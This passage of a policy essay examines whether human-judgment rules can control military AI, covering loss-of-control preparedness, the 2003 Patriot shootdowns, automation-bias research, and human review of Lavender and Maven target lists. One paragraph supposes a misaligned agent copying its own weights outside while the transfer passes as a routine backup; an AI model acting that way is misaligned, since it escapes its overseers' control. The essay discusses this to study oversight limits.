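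Governments can adopt a human-judgment requirement without agreeing about the future of AI. Scharre (2017), in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, told delegates that constant technical change made it hard to say whether delegating targeting to machines would make war more humane or cause more accidents. Rules written around a particular technology can also become outdated. Horowitz and Scharre point out that governments in the late nineteenth century correctly foresaw dangers from air-delivered weapons and poison gas, yet often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons as they matured. A rule about what people must do seems less likely to go out of date. An official who expects AGI within three years and another who considers it a fantasy can both vote for it. However, the rule assumes that people will still be able to exercise that judgment, and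 the two officials disagree about that too.

Think tanks probably also prescribe human judgment because the language is familiar. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in early 2020, extend the language of the weapons directive to all AI, under which personnel are expected to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care." Some of the same people have shaped both official policy and the think-tank literature. Scharre helped write the directive before he wrote about it for CNAS, and Horowitz wrote about military AI for CNAS before explaining the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official.

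### From accidental escalation to a human at the decision

When security analysts write about losing control, they often mean losing control of a crisis. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems react to one another and escalate a conflict faster than people can manage. NSCAI worries that automation will leave less time to calm a confrontation. The concern is serious because a war between nuclear powers could kill millions. It also makes requiring a human decision look like a natural remedy.

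Suppose a foreign coastguard ship bumps into an uncrewed patrol boat in disputed waters. The boat's software classifies the collision as an attack and recommends firing. If firing requires the approval of an officer on shore, the officer can look at the video, see a clumsy manoeuvre and refuse. The two governments then exchange complaints, and the software's mistake doesn't start a war. Ideally the officer also has information the software lacks, such as that the two foreign ministers are meeting that afternoon.

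The remedy works here because firing is a single, recognizable decision. The officer can check the recommendation against the video, and the boat, like a Patriot interceptor, will not resist a refusal. The possible damage is also limited, because the boat can't fire once its magazine is empty. Scharre observes that even a fully autonomous system presumably stops at some point, if only because its task is complete.

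An AI agent that maintains software on a military supply network may issue thousands of commands a day, none of which looks like a decision to use force. If it were misaligned and tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, the transfer might look like a routine backup. An officer who had to approve every command would need to spot the transfer among the others. Once the copy was running elsewhere, refusing the next command on the original machine would not stop it, and it would not run out of ammunition as a weapon would.

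Competition can weaken human-judgment requirements even in a military crisis. Horowitz and Scharre describe fears, shared by Chinese and American writers, that machines will speed up combat until people can't keep pace. Commanders might then give machines decisions they would rather leave to people, because they expect the enemy to do the same. A rule that depends on a person having time to think would come under the most pressure in an escalating crisis, when it would be most valuable.

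Many analysts see the problem as largely human. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, psychology and organizational behaviour will do more than technology to shape how people engage with AI and what that means for nuclear risk. This is plausible when the danger is an officer who trusts a false warning, but less so when a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, because better-trained officers and calmer institutions would not change the goal.

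### Containment, preparedness and resilience

Analysts who consider advanced AI more broadly often begin with problems in which there is no obvious decision for a person to approve. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. Such a model could quickly change the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace without anyone firing a weapon or asking permission to fire one. Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, also shares the older concern with escalation. According to NSI's summary of a later talk, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he warned that a race to build AGI could lead to instability and miscalculation,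 and that reducing one risk could make another worse. For example, a long safety review might prevent an accident but convince a government that it was falling behind.

In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argued that confusion over how to define and rank severe AI hazards made it harder for policymakers to see what was distinctive about each threat. Treating the patrol boat and the supply-network agent as a single "loss of control" problem is an example of this confusion.

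The RAND paper *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security around model weights and training methods. It also recommends that developers build strong safety cultures and design protection into their systems from the start. Good security could make it harder for a thief to take a model, and perhaps for a model to copy itself to outside systems. These measures depend on companies acting before anything goes wrong, rather than on an officer spotting the dangerous command at the last moment.

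Prevention may still fail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, an academic paper, separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the second case, an emergency plan that ends with someone switching the system off would not work. The paper instead calls for immediate investment to reduce what such an AI could attack. A government might, for example, disconnect a power station's controls from outside networks. That would be expensive, but it would also help against human hackers, so it could be worth doing even if no AI catastrophe occurred.

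More recent proposals also assume that prevention will miss some failures. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life and that a competitive national strategy should include resilience and risk management. CNAS (2025) lists loss of control as a possible consequence of advanced AI and emphasizes policymaker awareness and a fast response because the scenarios are so uncertain. The British think tank Chatham House wants international organizations to prepare tools they can use without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, could extend its crisis arrangements to a shock caused by AI.

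The table compares the reports whose remedies are easiest to set side by side.

| Report | Main danger | Main prescriptions | Place of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2016 | Autonomous weapons that repeatedly hit the wrong targets | A human fail-safe, training, caution about full autonomy | Main remedy |
| CNAS, 2021 | Inadvertent war | Testing, transparency, rules for encounters between forces | One option among several, strict only for nuclear weapons |
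| NSCAI, 2021 | Unintended escalation and unsafe weapons | Testing, talks with rivals, allied standards, research on verification | An accepted baseline, with a firm rule for nuclear launch |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Incidents in which people lose control of AI | Emergency preparedness, protection of model weights, safety culture | Not the main remedy |
| Jackson, 2026 | Persistent, damaging AI incidents | Resilience and risk management | Not the main remedy |

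The table supports calling human judgment the default remedy for failures of autonomous weapons, but not for loss of control in general. Even in the weapons literature it is rarely the only remedy, since both 2021 reports also rely heavily on testing. Limits on building dangerous systems have much less support in that literature. Outside nuclear weapons, the closest the three older reports come to such a limit is Scharre's remark about doing without some systems, and NSCAI opposed a global ban.

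It is harder to say which of the newer measures would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, start from the premise that this remains uncertain despite the many safeguards governments and companies have proposed. To identify the most promising ways to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, they consulted 24 American specialists in a Delphi study, which collects expert judgments over several rounds. The harms they considered included loss of human control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such expert opinion can help a government choose priorities, but it can't yet be checked against a real case because no loss-of-control catastrophe has occurred.

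People still make important decisions under these newer proposals, but in different places. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and participants must recommend a government response to a development in AI. They might consider ordering a company to shut down a model or cutting a network off from the internet. They will have those choices only if someone has already detected the problem and engineers have built a way to isolate the system.

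## The Patriot shootdowns and the evidence on automation bias

A human fail-safe works only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, American Patriot crews twice failed to notice, and their missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Several official inquiries followed, leaving a fairly full public record of both accidents. Psychologists had already begun using flight simulators to study why people follow wrong automated advice, and their results explain part of what the crews did.

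### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

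Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including a missing IFF reply. Its programmers had written broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. They also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know that Patriot was getting no reply from their aircraft.

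The Patriot crew were also short of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. That may be why they had not received the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. (An IFF set without power might not have answered that query either.)

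The failed IFF query probably made the crew more confident than it should have. The computer had already treated the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so it could not independently confirm the computer's classification. The crew needed evidence from another source, such as a controller who knew that two Tornados were flying home.

A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting is also dangerous if the target really is a missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*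 (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, the Army psychologist, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This in effect added a human in the loop to a mode that did not provide for one.

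On April 2, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command center, according to the Central Command summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director, the officer coordinating the batteries, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready status made it fire. Two interceptors launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

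Accounts differ on what people got wrong. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at both batteries and the command center mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile. On Hawley's account, they fired at a false track that matched no real object. Near the end of the flight, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the crews may never have known that they had hit an aircraft. On either account, agreement among three groups of operators did not protect White.

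The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He did not realize that his order amounted to approval to fire. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped unless it also made clear which action counted as approval.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this a clear case of hindsight bias, since the evidence looked decisive only once everyone knew the outcome. He thinks the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do.

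The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the campaign and, luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The restriction removed the danger to friendly aircraft, but also much of the protection Patriot was there to provide.

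### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, considered Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board found serious problems behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Air defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

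Friendly pilots also had reason to distrust Patriot. The Associated Press reported that on March 24 an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, damaging the radar but causing no American casualties.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the board examined. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but Hawley counts only eleven Patriot engagements, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very small chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft can produce a large share of false alarms. A crew that always trusted the system would still have been right in nine of the eleven engagements, so training crews to trust Patriot was not absurd, though it left them badly prepared for the other two.

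Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes more of the failure to the machine. It argues that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. This fits the British findings, which list the classification criteria as a contributory factor, along with the failed IFF, the crew's training and the routing of aircraft.

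In 1992, after Patriot's first war, Hawley warned in a paper that people have difficulty supervising automated air defenses. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. When Hawley later gave the paper to the Army's investigators, one of their senior technical specialists told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley agree on much of this history but differ on how far human operators can solve the problem. The board wanted more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley also recommends better training, but he says that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". An Army general described the problem to Hawley's organization as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one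 minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert for hours while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they are slow to work out what is going on and take over.

In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading data that their ship's system had reported correctly. The Patriot crews, by contrast, acted on wrong information. More trust in the computer might have helped aboard the Vincennes, but it would have made matters worse in Kuwait. Instructing operators to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, is therefore of little use unless they can tell whether its information is correct.

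*Machine Failing* (2024) covers both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns and traces such accidents to the way the military buys and develops software. It also examines an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked incoming missiles less precisely after its computer had been running for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted operators would run the system that long without restarting it. An attentive operator would have had little chance of spotting the fault from the console.

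"Automation bias" may not be the right name for what happened in 2003, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that the machine was wrong. Most of the misplaced trust came earlier, when officers wrote the training and engineers set the classification criteria. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board and Hawley disagreed about how much the tactical director should have inferred from the contrary evidence. Still, the Army investigation that Hawley's laboratory was responsible for found that unwarranted reliance on automation was a major contributor to both shootdowns.

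### Missed events and wrongly followed advice

Experiments can separate these causes because the researchers decide what evidence each participant sees. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better, and according to Aviation Today, those with it had much lower response rates.

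Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors (missing what the machine fails to flag) and commission errors (following its bad advice). A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on has made an omission error. A pilot makes a commission error by trusting a false warning light and shutting down an engine whose gauges all look normal.

The students' results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good machine gives you the machine's accuracy plus the person's full attention, since people seem to pay somewhat less attention once the machine is there. The results do not show that aircraft would be safer without automation. An aid can make people worse at catching its failures and still reduce the total number of accidents if it fails rarely enough.

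Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its incorrect directives. The F/A-18 shootdown is consistent with this result, since operators in three places made the same mistake. A second reviewer probably helps more if they have a different source of information, or at least do not know what the first reviewer concluded.

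In the same experiment, participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. This makes sense because someone warned about bad advice can compare each piece of advice with the instruments, but when the automation gives no alert, nothing prompts the person to check. The only defense is then to scan everything constantly, which is the work the automation was supposed to take over.

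Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who were used to computerized cockpits. Telling the pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The second finding came from an analysis after the experiment, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Careful people might be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. Armed forces often rely on formal responsibility to make officers careful, and these results give only limited support to that practice.

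The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any rule that relies on an overseer's report. An officer might sincerely say that he checked three independent indications before approving a strike when only one was on the screen. A log of what the screen displayed would be better evidence.

None of these experiments tested soldiers operating a weapon, and all are more than twenty years old. The students, who used a basic simulator, had less training than a Patriot crew and much less reason to be careful. The pilots are a closer match, but a real crew must also cope with fear and fatigue, and may be trained to trust the system, as the Patriot crews were. Those conditions are unlikely to make checking easier.

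### A worked example of human review

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the wrong ones will approve the other 60, while a reviewer who catches 90 percent will approve only 10. Both arrangements would equally satisfy a rule requiring human approval.

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. Suppose the first reviewer, who is trusting, rejects 2 percent of the 900 correct recommendations, and the second, who is suspicious, rejects 20 percent.

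| Invented example | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 60 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 18 | 180 |
| All recommendations approved | 942 | 730 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The suspicious reviewer prevents 50 more wrong approvals but rejects 162 more correct recommendations. If all mistakes of the same kind do equal harm, the suspicious reviewer is the better choice only when a wrong approval does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may well be true for a planned airstrike, since a commander who turns down a good target can often return to it later, but it might not be for missile defense, where rejecting one correct warning could let a missile hit a crowded barracks.

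At one minute per recommendation, about as long as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, the 1,000 reviews would take nearly 17 hours, and few people would still be catching 90 percent of the errors at the end. This decline in accuracy matters for missile crews and for officers who approve long lists of software-generated targets.

The problem would remain even with a more accurate machine. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer might see no errors for weeks and would have even less reason to stay alert. Total mistakes would probably fall, but mostly because the machine had improved. The calculation also assumes that errors do not depend on who is checking. If a system selected the errors its reviewer was least likely to catch, the 90 percent figure would no longer apply.

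To fill in a table like this for a real system, officials would have to test reviewers on cases with known answers, including plenty in which the machine is wrong, and also measure how often the reviewers reject correct advice. Without those figures, officials can't tell whether human review improves decisions.

### When a human check makes a flawed system acceptable

The scholar Ben Green has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. An agency might refuse to buy a system that makes too many errors to act alone, but buy it if someone promises that a person will review its output. If the reviewer catches few of the errors, the agency has bought a system that is not much safer than the one it would have refused. The promise may also do harm, because it leads people affected by the system to believe that someone is protecting them.

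Patriot offers some evidence for this argument. Hawley writes that automated air defenses operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how contractors built the systems or how soldiers used them. Officials confidently said they met it, even when meeting it meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

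Such a rule can also shift blame to the last person in the chain. The board that investigated the F/A-18 shootdown recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although the arrangement he was using had turned a preparatory order into a command to fire. The Navy also held the Gettysburg's captain responsible for that ship's mistake in 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigators did so despite the IFF fault, unreliable data links and a crew that had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The captain may still have made a bad decision, and the investigators thought he had enough information to avoid it, but relieving a captain of command does not fix a faulty IFF system.

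Green's argument is weaker if the realistic alternative to a flawed system with a human check is the same system without one. The Patriot operators could abort an interceptor in flight, and a person with even a small chance of stopping a mistake is better than nobody. Rejecting Patriot altogether in 2003 would not have been sensible either, given the nine missiles it engaged. The Tornado inquiry is also a counterexample to Green's argument about blame, since neither country's investigators attributed the accident to crew negligence, and the British listed about eight other factors.

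The argument suggests that governments should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until they have evidence that the reviewer catches errors, but it doesn't show that they should drop human-oversight rules. In the invented example, an official who approves the system because a human is in the loop should have to show whether that person is the 40 percent reviewer or the 90 percent one.

### Training, interfaces and doctrine

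Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more hopeful. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they argue that organizations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. They draw on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defenses. Case studies like these are useful for finding what went wrong but less useful for measuring how often a remedy works, because nobody can rerun the accident with a different display or a better-trained crew.

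Training has the most direct experimental support, but the evidence is mixed. The crew experiment suggests that teaching people about automation bias makes them less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing what the machine misses. After 2003, the Army began to include incidents like the shootdowns in Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not make the training substantially longer, and its personnel system kept moving operators to other jobs before they became experts. In later tests of Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when the tests departed from the script.

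Hawley wants crews to practise on hard and ambiguous cases instead of memorizing drills. That seems right, since a crew that has seen only real threats in training learns to always fire. He concedes that simulators do not reproduce extreme situations well, and those are the ones where a human needs to step in. The Gettysburg accident led the Navy to start 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone, but it is too early to know whether they have reduced mistaken engagements.

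Changes to equipment and displays can address causes that training can't. The British investigators concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented Patriot from classifying the Tornado as a missile. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure, and that a controller check each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Either measure might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the problem in time to act.

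The IFF problem that misled the Gettysburg's watch also affected other ships, and the Navy says it has spent over $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system since the accident. A display showing "IFF unreliable" would probably have helped that crew more than another warning about trusting computers. Discouragingly, the Defense Science Board had already asked the Pentagon in 2005 to fix its friend-or-foe equipment.

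Designers also have to decide how much to automate. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* recommends full automation mainly for tasks that require no flexibility and have a low probability of failure. Shooting down a ballistic missile comes closer to that description than identifying unknown aircraft over a busy base. Patriot's automatic mode made it hard to treat the two tasks differently, because operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely. Adding such points would let a crew leave fast, clear cases to the machine and slow down the doubtful ones.

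Doctrine, the military's standing guidance on how to fight, can reduce the number of doubtful cases. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British investigators found that the planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. If they had, the aircraft might have taken another route, sparing the Patriot crew a one-minute decision. Stricter rules of engagement could also have required more evidence before the battery fired, but a crew under attack by a real missile would then lose seconds looking for that evidence.

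The Army says it has adopted several of these remedies. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connect battalions with higher headquarters, and software that better identifies and classifies objects. It does not report how much these changes reduced the risk of shooting at friendly aircraft. Fratricide is rare enough that a few years without an incident would prove little about whether the changes worked, so the best evidence would come from realistic exercises with friendly aircraft, broken equipment and misleading tracks.

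Some reformers want that evidence before the military commits to a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon is in service. It proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hawley makes a similar complaint about Patriot. He says that by the time the Army runs its formal tests, most opportunities to change a design have passed, and there is rarely time or money to go back.

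Specialists often can't tell whether people and a machine will work well together until they have watched experienced operators use a prototype. Certifying a system from its design documents might therefore mean approving one with the same problems as the Patriot. It would be more useful to pay for a prototype first, have trained crews try it on cases where it is wrong, and make the contract depend on how many of those errors they catch.

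## Human approval of machine-made target lists: Lavender and Maven

A Patriot crew has a minute or less to decide because a missile may be about to hit it. An officer approving planned airstrikes usually has no such deadline, but the time available for each target depends on how many are waiting. Some militaries now get these targets from decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Israeli intelligence officers say they used one called Lavender in Gaza, and American forces used another, the Maven Smart System, against Iran in 2026.

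### What +972 Magazine alleged about Lavender

The main allegations come from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system was trained on data about known members and used to find people who resembled them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

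The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For supposed junior militants, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. A separate estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill followed this check.

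The evidence for these claims is uneven. Four people gave the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing his own work. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relied on the same six officers, whose testimony Abraham had shared before publication, so it does not independently confirm what they said. The newspaper also spoke to sources about earlier wars, who recalled that staff discussed each proposed human target and a legal adviser signed off.

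If 10 percent of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number may have been higher, because the officers said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and at times the list included police and civil defense workers. A sample checked at one threshold can't give the error rate at a lower one. The Guardian also reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if all of them were on the list, 7,000 to 12,000 of the people marked, or 19 to 32 percent, would not have belonged to it. Some of those would have been members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimates were rough, so this comparison is only a reason to doubt that the 90 percent accuracy rate held when the list was at its longest.

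### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

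Abraham's sources say the army itself dropped the requirement for an independent examination, and the IDF says it did not. Part of the conflict could still come from officers skipping an examination that the rules required. The speed of target production is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 IDF statement that acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

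The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecturer said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. The system may not have been Lavender, but it made the kind of prediction the IDF later denied making.

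If the officers' account is right, the human check could not catch the errors that mattered most. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. A reviewer who hears a man's voice on that phone will approve the strike. Listening for a minute instead of 20 seconds would make little difference, because the reviewer would need other evidence about who the man was.

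B. still defended the arrangement, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that no army at war has time to investigate every junior militant. The first argument has some force, because grieving or angry people also misidentify targets, and Abraham gives no error rate for the older method. The second is weaker. One officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, "another 36,000" targets were waiting. An army with so many targets loses very little by wrongly rejecting one, which is a reason for stricter review.

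Even with better identification, many of the civilians would still have died. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and preferred to strike these men at home. A strike could therefore kill a family even when Lavender had correctly identified the father. People chose both that policy and the threshold, and they could have changed either one. Lavender was not out of control by the definition used here. On the officers' account, it was a case of misplaced trust that the army had made into a procedure.

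### From satellite image to commander's approval

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to warfare. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco wrote it after her team watched one of the exercises and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors.

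Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy howitzer. Maven combines the image with data from other sensors, and a computer-vision algorithm highlights the shape as a possible target. An intelligence analyst decides whether the shape is a howitzer. The staff then determine its location, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against other targets and match it with a unit and a munition. Maven sends the request up the chain of command. If the commander approves, the unit fires, and analysts examine later images to assess the damage. Without Maven, soldiers do much of the collecting, matching and asking for permission by hand.

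Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET said that passing a target digitally from one part of the force to another now takes less than a minute. Army leaders hope units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour.

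These results measure efficiency in exercises, not how often the smaller cell approved a wrong target compared with the larger one. Much of the saved labour was probably clerical work, such as retyping coordinates, which doesn't make anyone safer. But some of the 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes while doing it.

Probasco gives one encouraging example of human control, in which operators switched off an algorithm after seeing it become less accurate. They could do this partly because a soldier can see from the picture that a highlighted shape is a shed. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in the same way, so a Lavender reviewer would have found it much harder to notice any decline in accuracy.

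### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

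CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, citing experts, puts the first day at only about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons can't both be right if they count the same thing. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

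According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Washington Post and the Guardian, Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, recommended weapons, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal evaluation could help a busy military lawyer, but it also means that the same system may supply both a recommendation and the case for accepting it. A reviewer could mistake the evaluation for independent confirmation of the recommendation, as with the failed identification query that preceded the Tornado shootdown.

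Some reports gave most of the credit or blame to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One quoted a Pentagon programmer as saying that the department had built a "Claude-based system" into many of its main operational decisions over the previous year. Defense One (2026) cautions that this account is not quite right, because Claude is one part of the larger Maven system.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Maven's general role in the campaign does not show that it proposed the school as a target, or that a person approved the strike without checking it properly.

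The Pentagon has since given Maven a more permanent place. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered its adoption across the forces, a change due to take effect by the end of September, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). Palantir, which builds Maven, says the software makes no lethal decisions by itself and that humans always control the selection and approval of targets. Critics quoted by Tech Brew worry that this oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can approve targets without scrutinizing them.

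### How a longer list shortens each review

The average time available for each target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. For example, 20 reviewers who each work a ten-hour shift have 200 hours in total.

| Targets to review in one shift | Average time for each |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds |
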